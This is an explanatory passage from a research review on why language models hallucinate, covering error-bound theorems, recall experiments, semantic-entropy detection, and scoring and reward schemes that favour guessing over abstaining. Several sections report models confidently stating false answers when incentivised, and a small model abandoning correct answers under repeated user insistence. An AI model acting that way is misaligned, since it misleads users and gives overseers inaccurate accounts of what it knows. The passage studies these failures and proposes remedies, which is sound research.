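Theorem 1 also covers errors that are not caused by missing facts. A type of model may be unable to represent the right answer, or training may not have found it. For example, trigram models, the dominant language models of the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability in both cases. If the two openings are equally common and "her mind" and "his mind" are the only possible endings, the model is wrong half the time, no matter how much text it was trained on. A model that uses the whole sentence as context does not have this limitation.

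Kalai and colleagues include miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK in this class because a reasoning model counted them correctly. A model can't work out Adam Kalai's birthday by reasoning, so it must either use a source or abstain.

Some questions have a fully determined answer that no practical model can work out. A model without the key can do no better than chance at decrypting a message in a secure cipher, so Theorem 1 implies that a calibrated model will produce wrong decryptions. Abstaining is a valid response here as well. Mistakes in the training text also cause errors, but the proofs assume error-free training text.

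### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the singleton rate, miscalibration and hallucination are related. They used Kalai and Vempala's version of the bound, which is the singleton rate minus miscalibration and some small terms.

Miao and Kearns's simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 statements sampled from a film database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often the facts were repeated, then had the models generate new statements. A statement that combined Timothée Chalamet and *Dune: Part Two* with the wrong director would count as a hallucination. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent.

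A hallucination rate of half the singleton rate doesn't contradict the bound, because miscalibration also rose. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of missing facts. Once a bigram model has generated the director, the film no longer affects its predictions, so it can combine parts of different true statements. Models that used more context hallucinated less, which suggests that some of the errors came from limited context, like those of a trigram model.

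Miao and Kearns also deliberately raised miscalibration by giving extra weight to a small part of the training data while the singleton rate stayed the same. Giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the statements cut hallucination by half in some cases. They then fine-tuned four small pretrained models on invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5 percent of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40 percent.

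The 40 percent figure doesn't apply to the kind of network behind most chatbots, a single decoder that generates text from left to right. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, which are of this kind, the same late repetition increased hallucination. Repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10 percent. Repetition at both the start and the end made little or no difference in any of the models. Repetition also has a drawback that the hallucination rate doesn't measure. The models generated these statements without a prompt, so a model can lower its rate by returning more often to facts it has learned well, which doesn't help someone who asks about a person missing from the training data. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may become prone to bringing up the repeated facts.

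These results support the direction the theory predicts more than its exact numbers. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide without strictly checking it, and they found that the exact coefficients varied a lot between models and data sets. The study is also not fully independent, since the initials and affiliations of its two listed reviewers match those of Kalai and Vempala. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that if a base model is well calibrated, its hallucination rate can be estimated from simple counts in the training data. A direct test would make this estimate for a base model trained on the web and compare it with how often the model is wrong.

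### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, although some writers have concluded from results like these that it is. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and replies "I don't know" to anything outside its range. If the database has no errors, the system never makes a false statement. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the system fits ordinary text very badly and has a large δ. Developers can use post-training to make a language model behave more like this system, but the model becomes somewhat less calibrated.

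Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue for the opposite conclusion from the theory of computation. They assume that each input has exactly one correct output and count any other output as a hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in some class, list all the questions, and write down every answer. Then define the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it could look like this:

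| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **no** |
| Truth, by construction | no | yes | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong on at least one question. The list can be infinite and can include every stage of every model's training, so adding parameters or data doesn't prevent these errors. A slightly different construction makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

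The proof is sound, but it supports a much weaker conclusion about real models than the paper's title suggests. It shows that every model fails on some possible truth, but that truth is defined by contradicting the models. It doesn't show that models must fail on facts such as capital cities or drug doses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument and makes explicit its premise that the truth can be defined from outside the set of models. Xu and colleagues also list natural tasks that would take current models too long, such as writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. With n = 50 there are about a quadrillion strings. A larger model couldn't write them all out either, but it could decline the task.

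Being wrong on infinitely many inputs can also be harmless. For example, nobody would notice if a model failed on every question longer than a million pages. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which a single ground truth makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs, and still reaches the conclusion in its title. Diagonalization doesn't bound the probability of an error, which is what matters to a user.

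Abstention is the main point of disagreement. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem doesn't cover models with outside information such as a database. They restrict their claim to models that must eventually answer some unfamiliar questions. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) goes further and counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. The database system is allowed to leave questions unanswered. Its critics don't allow this, and they can call every failure a hallucination only by abandoning the word's usual meaning, a false or unsupported statement presented as true. Under that meaning, hallucination is avoidable in principle, and what matters is how many useful answers a system loses by avoiding it.

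*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) treats a language as an infinite set of valid strings. An algorithm receives more and more strings from an unknown language on a known list of candidates, and must produce new valid strings without feedback on whether its output is right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every countable list of candidates, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors and then produces new valid strings forever, though these may come from an ever narrower part of the language.

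Numbers can stand in for sentences here. Suppose the algorithm has seen every whole number from −5 to 1,000. The language might be all whole numbers from −5 upwards, or all whole numbers. The algorithm can safely produce 1,001, which is valid in both cases. Producing −6 may be an error, because it is valid only in the second case. But if the language is all whole numbers and the algorithm never goes below the smallest number it has seen, it leaves out infinitely many valid numbers.

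Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable for most interesting lists of candidate languages. They define breadth as the ability to produce every valid string not yet seen. If no algorithm can identify the language from valid examples alone, then no generator that writes token by token can achieve full breadth without errors. This result covers language models, including those that call other programs. For generators whose output eventually settles down, it holds even if they may leave out any finite number of valid strings.

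This theorem doesn't rule out the database system, because that system gives up breadth. So does a trivial example that Kalavasis and colleagues mention, a model that only outputs "I am a language model". Full breadth is a very strict requirement, and useful systems can do without it. Kalavasis and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Wei later found an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial fraction of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some lists of candidates, allowing a higher rate of hallucination gives no extra breadth.

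All these theorems concern what happens after unlimited data, so they don't give error rates for actual models. Because they already assume unlimited data, more text of the same kind can't remove the conflict. But Kalavasis and colleagues prove that an algorithm that also sees strings labeled as invalid can achieve full breadth without errors for every countable list. In the example with numbers, it is enough to learn that −6 is wrong. Pretraining text seldom has such labels, but people who rate a model's answers in post-training routinely provide them.

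## Facts a model holds but fails to use, and signs that it is guessing

When a model gets a fact wrong even though the fact appears many times in its training text, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. More parameters or data can help a model store a fact, but may do little to help it retrieve one it already holds.

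### Telling stored facts from missing ones

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion separated the two causes by testing each fact in several ways. Their running example is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To find out whether a model has stored a fact, they give it the Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and let it continue. Assistants don't always continue a text in the expected way, so a second test puts a direct question at the end of the same passage. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning, because otherwise it might work out the answer from other facts. It answers each test eight times, and another model grades the answers. If $c$ answers are correct and $i$ are incorrect, the score is

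$$g=\frac{c}{c+i}$$

A model *encodes* a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of these two tests. To *know* the fact, it must score above 0.5 on all four of a further set of questions, which come without the passage. Two ask where Oasis played its first gig, and two reverse the question and ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues ask these four questions with and without "thinking", meaning reasoning steps before the answer. This gives five profiles:

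| Profile | Encoded? | Known? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Yes | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

Researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without thinking and 11 to 12 percent with it. In models trained for reasoning, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they encoded but did not recall directly. It recovered only 5 to 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored.

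The two thresholds exaggerate the gap somewhat, because encoding requires success on either of two tests and knowing requires success on all four. If a model had a 0.9 probability of passing each test, independently of the others, it would count as encoding 99 percent of the facts but knowing only 66 percent. The real effect is smaller because results on related questions aren't independent. A gap remains even on the direct questions alone, where GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded.

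Recall failed most often on obscure facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited, but the gap in recall was wider. It directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3 percent of the obscure ones. GPT-5's recall fell from 82.9 to 74 percent when the question was reversed. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any model, so the models could recognize answers they failed to produce.

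### What larger models and more data change

In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85 percent of the facts, and the largest, with 27 billion, failed to encode 23 percent. The share of facts that a model encoded but couldn't recall directly grew with size, to as much as 40 percent. In *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026), a report for the news site VentureBeat, Calderon says that neither a larger model nor more data helps if the facts are already encoded.

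This is probably too strong. The smallest Gemma model can't have recalled more than the 15 percent of facts it encoded. The largest encoded 77 percent of the facts and failed to recall at most 40 percent of the total, so it recalled at least 37 percent directly. Its recall failures were more common partly because it had more facts to recall. Popular facts were also recalled better, which suggests that repetition in the training text makes a fact easier to retrieve, although page views are only a rough guide to how often the text mentions something.

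Calderon's point holds better for the strongest models. Storing the rest of these facts would gain them at most 5 percentage points, far less than retrieving the ones they already store. Calderon and colleagues suggest adding question-and-answer pairs to the pretraining data, which changes the kind of data, or improving retrieval in post-training. Thinking already improves retrieval, but it takes more computation, and a model would have to detect when it needs to think.

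The 95 to 98 percent figure applies only to Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favor in training. A birthday that appears in only one obituary, the sort of fact the singleton rate counts, is much less likely to be stored.

A conversation can also make a fact harder to retrieve. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings, and then sent it up to four messages insisting on a wrong answer. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, gave in on 300 of 313 questions. When asked again, it was right 8 percent of the time in the same conversation and 89 percent of the time in a new one, though the wording of the final question also differed between the two. In a smaller set of 46 cases with the same wording, it got 16 right with the full argument in context and 42 right with only the original question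 and a neutral reply. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave in almost as often, but was right every time when asked again in the same conversation.

### TrapQA

A model that can retrieve two facts separately may still fail to apply them when a question depends on both. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a benchmark called TrapQA to test this. Its larger part, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions. Each gives a short biography that fits two similar scientists, adds one detail that rules out one of them, and asks which scientist it describes. In a simple illustration, the choice is between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the biography describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model may still choose Einstein because so much text links him with relativity.

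Hu and colleagues also asked each model a separate question about each of the two scientists, to check whether it had the facts needed to decide. The models had no web search.

| Model | Thinking | Wrong answers | Wrong answers when both facts were known | Share of wrong answers with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
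| DeepSeek V3.2 | None | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little thinking got 699 questions wrong, though it had answered both separate questions correctly in about 424 of those cases. Without reasoning, DeepSeek hardly benefited from having the facts. It was wrong 34.5 percent of the time when it had both facts and 41.3 percent when it didn't, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. With reasoning, its two error rates were 6.0 and 27.9 percent. Gemini's low error rates are harder to interpret because it helped write the questions.

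When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4 percent. The models can therefore compare two scientists well when given the facts, but have difficulty recalling the right fact on their own.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to how often different associations appear in the training text. If $y_s$ is the tempting answer, $y^*$ the right one and $z$ the prompt, they prove that

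$$\frac{P(y_s\mid z)}{P(y^*\mid z)}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\pi_s}{\pi^*}$$

where $\pi_s$ and $\pi^*$ are the frequencies of the tempting and the correct association in the training text. If the tempting one is ten times as frequent, the model is at least about ten times as likely to give the wrong answer. But the theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two associations, although it contains the deciding detail. This comes close to assuming the failure that the theorem is meant to explain. In a looser version, the prompt can shift the balance by a limited amount, and a large enough difference in frequency still wins.

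The experiments don't test this explanation directly, because Hu and colleagues could not count how often each association appears in the training text. Fame is the most obvious substitute for that count, but GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one (8.2 percent of questions) than on the rest (13.5 percent). Hu and colleagues conclude that models are led to the wrong scientist by particular associations, such as a scientist's link with an award or a university, rather than by fame in general. The results are better evidence that models fail to apply facts they have than that frequency is the reason.

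The other part of TrapQA has 500 questions about everyday choices, and each prompt contains all the information needed to answer. One question that inspired it asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Gemini got 3.6 percent of the 500 wrong, GPT 8.8 percent, Claude 16.2 percent and DeepSeek 36.4 percent. Under the narrower definition of hallucination, these mistakes count as reasoning errors, not hallucinations.

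### Recognizing a name

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal sign that it is about to guess. Models' behavior suggests that they often have one. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested which people models recognize. Models often answered "unknown" for little-known names and almost never did for very famous ones, but some models wrote a confident biography every time.

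Researchers have traced part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to a concept, and turned them up or down to see how the output changed. Features that promote an "I can't answer" response appear to be active by default whenever a user asks a question, and a familiar name activates other features that suppress them. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers turned up the features for familiar names in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

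This mechanism fails when a model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The features for familiar names were weakly active, and turning them down far enough made the model decline to answer. The same mechanism could explain why models in Fan and colleagues' small experiment made up more about real but obscure items than about invented ones.

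The researchers had to set these features well beyond their usual levels to get clear effects, so the experiments don't establish how much the model normally relies on them. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined this problem in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model in which earlier work had found one feature for known names and another for unknown names. Raising the unknown-name feature far above its normal range increased abstention on questions about unknown names from 33 to 79 percent. But setting it to a high value within that range increased abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

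Che and Li then copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a similar question about a known one. If the model normally used this feature to decide whether to abstain, it should have abstained about as often as it does for unknown names. The change closed only 12 percent of the gap between the two abstention rates, again too little to rule out chance. A broader pattern, the average difference in the network's activity between known and unknown names, closed 27 percent of the gap in Gemma and 89 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. Yet removing this pattern from Llama's unknown names reduced the gap by only 7 percent, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. These models evidently register whether a name is familiar, but the signal doesn't seem to be confined to a single feature.

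### Semantic entropy

Another way to detect guessing is to ask the same question several times. A model that is guessing a birthday will usually give a different date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure. Their method samples ten answers at random and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. If $p_c$ is the share of the answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy in bits is

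$$\text{SE}=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| One group of ten | 0 bits |
| A group of eight and a group of two | 0.7 bits |
| Five groups of two | 2.3 bits |
| Ten different answers | 3.3 bits |

This simple version needs only the text of the answers. The standard version also weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and the two perform about equally well.

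Farquhar and colleagues evaluated semantic entropy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. The models, which included LLaMA 2 and Falcon, are now dated. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

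The grouping can also raise false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The method counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because the model must answer each question several times and the answers must then be compared. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that need less compute and use the network's internal activity, including one that predicts from the question alone whether the answer will be correct.

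Semantic entropy has done much worse on other test sets. In *BEACON* (2026), it scored 0.595 alone and 0.825 when combined with 30 other signals, such as whether the answer changes when the question is rephrased.

### Falsehoods that a model repeats

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among a model's answers, so it can't detect a falsehood that the model gives every time. If a model answers ten times that bats are blind, the answers form one group and the entropy is 0 bits, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit. They designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, not for misconceptions learned from the training text.

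Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, no better than chance, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the other errors became much rarer as size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Larger models in these families therefore make fewer errors, but detection by sampling misses a larger share of them.

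The share of hallucinations that a model repeats identically across samples depends on the model and the questions. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave the same answer in all ten samples for about 12 percent of its hallucinations on one question set. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain. This might expose some of the repeated guesses, but probably not a misconception that the model reproduces with confidence.

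In a long answer, an earlier error can make a later one look more certain. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower on the later claims, although there were almost four times as many of them.

A second model can help detect errors because different models rarely repeat the same falsehood. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognize errors from a model's internal activity. When the training and test questions came from the same set, it scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent errors. Adding the internal activity of a second model that read the same answer raised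 this to between 0.81 and 0.93.

Checking an answer against a source can work better still. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to Scientist QA. Semantic entropy scored 0.528, barely above chance, but a program that compared each answer with the full profiles of both scientists scored 0.987.

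## Why guessing survives post-training, and what reduces it

Models often have some internal sign that they are guessing, so post-training could teach them to abstain when it appears. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models discourages abstaining. They prove that when an abstention and a wrong answer both score zero, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. One of the finitely many plausible answers is right, so at least one has a probability above zero and therefore a positive expected score.

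In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. In one run, they didn't mention scoring in the prompt. In the other, they told the model that only right answers earn credit, so it should make its best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
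| GPT-5-mini, no mention of scoring | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, instruction to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no mention of scoring | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, instruction to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the older o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt included an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy. Its extra guesses produced 5.8 more right answers and 55.9 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so they were worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a tenth of the credit for a right one.

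### How the main benchmarks score uncertainty

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, including SWE-bench, which tests software fixes, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nine of the ten graded responses only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user chats on a 10-point scale. Under its grading instructions, a response that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" can therefore score lower than a made-up answer. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

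The ten benchmarks are not a random sample, because Kalai and colleagues chose leaderboards for their influence. One of the four leaderboards draws on HELM, a larger collection of hundreds of tests, and in some of those tests "I don't know" is the right answer.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target $t$ to each question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $q$ of being right, its expected score is

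$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3. A guess with a 60 percent chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and one with an 80 percent chance scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. The first version of the paper mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 for this target, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67 percent confidence and so conflict with the instruction.

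Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several Indian entrance exams have used, as the American SAT formerly did. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, and that the penalty should apply to benchmarks developers already care about, such as SWE-bench. A separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside many tests that reward guessing.

The harm done by a wrong answer varies, so no single rate of abstention suits every use if the prompt doesn't state the penalty for errors. If it does, the best policy at every confidence target is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds that target.

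Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would change which methods look good. They took a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree, and applied it to four models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Accuracy, no mention of scoring | Same, with the consistency check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with the consistency check |
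|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but would adopt it if they used the stated penalty. Kalai and colleagues report that the check also helps when the penalty is zero, but there they replaced it with a procedure that picks the better of the two answers, so the result isn't evidence about abstaining.

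Stating the penalty in the prompt helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the prompt stated the penalty and 0.05 when it didn't, while Grok 4 scored 0.22 and 0.02. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had always abstained.

### Whether benchmarks really cause the guessing

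The argument assumes that leaderboards affect how models behave. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the research that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use the scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, and note that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the same benchmarks. This evidence is circumstantial because it doesn't show that a developer ever rejected a more cautious model for its lower score.

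Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so training would encourage guessing even if nobody published a leaderboard. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. Its stated confidence became less reliable than before on kinds of questions it had not been trained on.

Still, the incentive to guess can't be overwhelming, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy, and OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. In a talk about the research, Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, said that post-training reduces hallucination overall compared with the base model. Error penalties are also becoming more common. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses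 a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, as Artificial Analysis does. This corresponds to a confidence target of 50 percent, which is too low for medical doses, and Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the target in the prompt. They acknowledge that leaving it out has one advantage, since real users rarely specify how sure they want a model to be.

Human ratings may also reward confidence, but the evidence is weaker. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, asserts that human feedback favors a confident style over accuracy, but doesn't test this. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that users miss false answers that sound convincing. Raters can't mark down errors they don't notice, so they could reward confident errors even if they don't prefer confidence. However, Kalai and colleagues cite work in which training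 on human feedback made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters may well find it easier to recognize a famous conspiracy theory as false than to notice a wrong date.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself. Their model writes an answer and then a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

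$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting.

| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.01 |

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states exactly $p$, and it then equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's probability of being right.

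Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model can get a perfect reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this reward fell to 0 percent accuracy. With a correctness term added, it got 63 percent on the same questions. A logarithmic penalty has a similar flaw even with a correctness term. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, given with 50 percent confidence, would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

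Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from many of the questions. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other question sets | Calibration error on the six |
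|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues just prompted the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyze its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate confidence model achieved much of the same improvement, but it requires running a second large network.

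An error of 0.21 on other question sets is still large, and the improvement may not transfer at all. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), training another Qwen model with a reward that used only the Brier score cut its calibration error on trivia questions from 42 to 16 percent. Its error on arithmetic word problems, which were not in the training, stayed at 32 to 33 percent.

Calibration here refers to a model's stated confidence, while in Theorem 1 it refers to how often a model generates each response. A model can therefore abstain on every unfamiliar birthday and still have well-calibrated stated confidence.

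A model that states its confidence accurately can still give wrong answers. The model trained with the calibration reward got 38 percent of the HotpotQA questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that was always wrong would have no calibration error if it always stated zero confidence. Some users ignore low stated confidence, so it may be better to withhold the answer in those cases.

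*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a rule that withholds any answer whose stated confidence is below the user's target. Averaging the score over all possible targets gives the same reward as Damani and colleagues'. On difficult mathematics problems, the rule raised the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 for the paper's 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 0.207 for GPT-5. This comparison favors the Qwen model because it was trained on mathematics. But on SimpleQA, its calibration error was about the same as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

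Good calibration doesn't seem to require a large model. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can report that, while a model that has learned some must estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

### Training a model to abstain

Wu and colleagues also tried Kalai and colleagues' proposal directly as a training method, with a random target in each prompt and the matching penalty in the reward. The method failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the target, and too often even when the target was zero. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the noise from training on many targets at once.

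He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause in GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. GRPO samples several responses to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two of four responses are wrong and two abstain. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0. With a penalty of 9, they are −9, −9, 0 and 0. Both sets become −1, −1, 1 and 1 after these steps, so the size of the penalty has no effect. The size matters only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which was rare.

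He and colleagues removed the division. This made penalties near a target of 1 large enough to destabilize training, so the team gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets. The scaling shrinks the gain from a correct answer and the loss from a wrong one in the same proportion, so it doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent.

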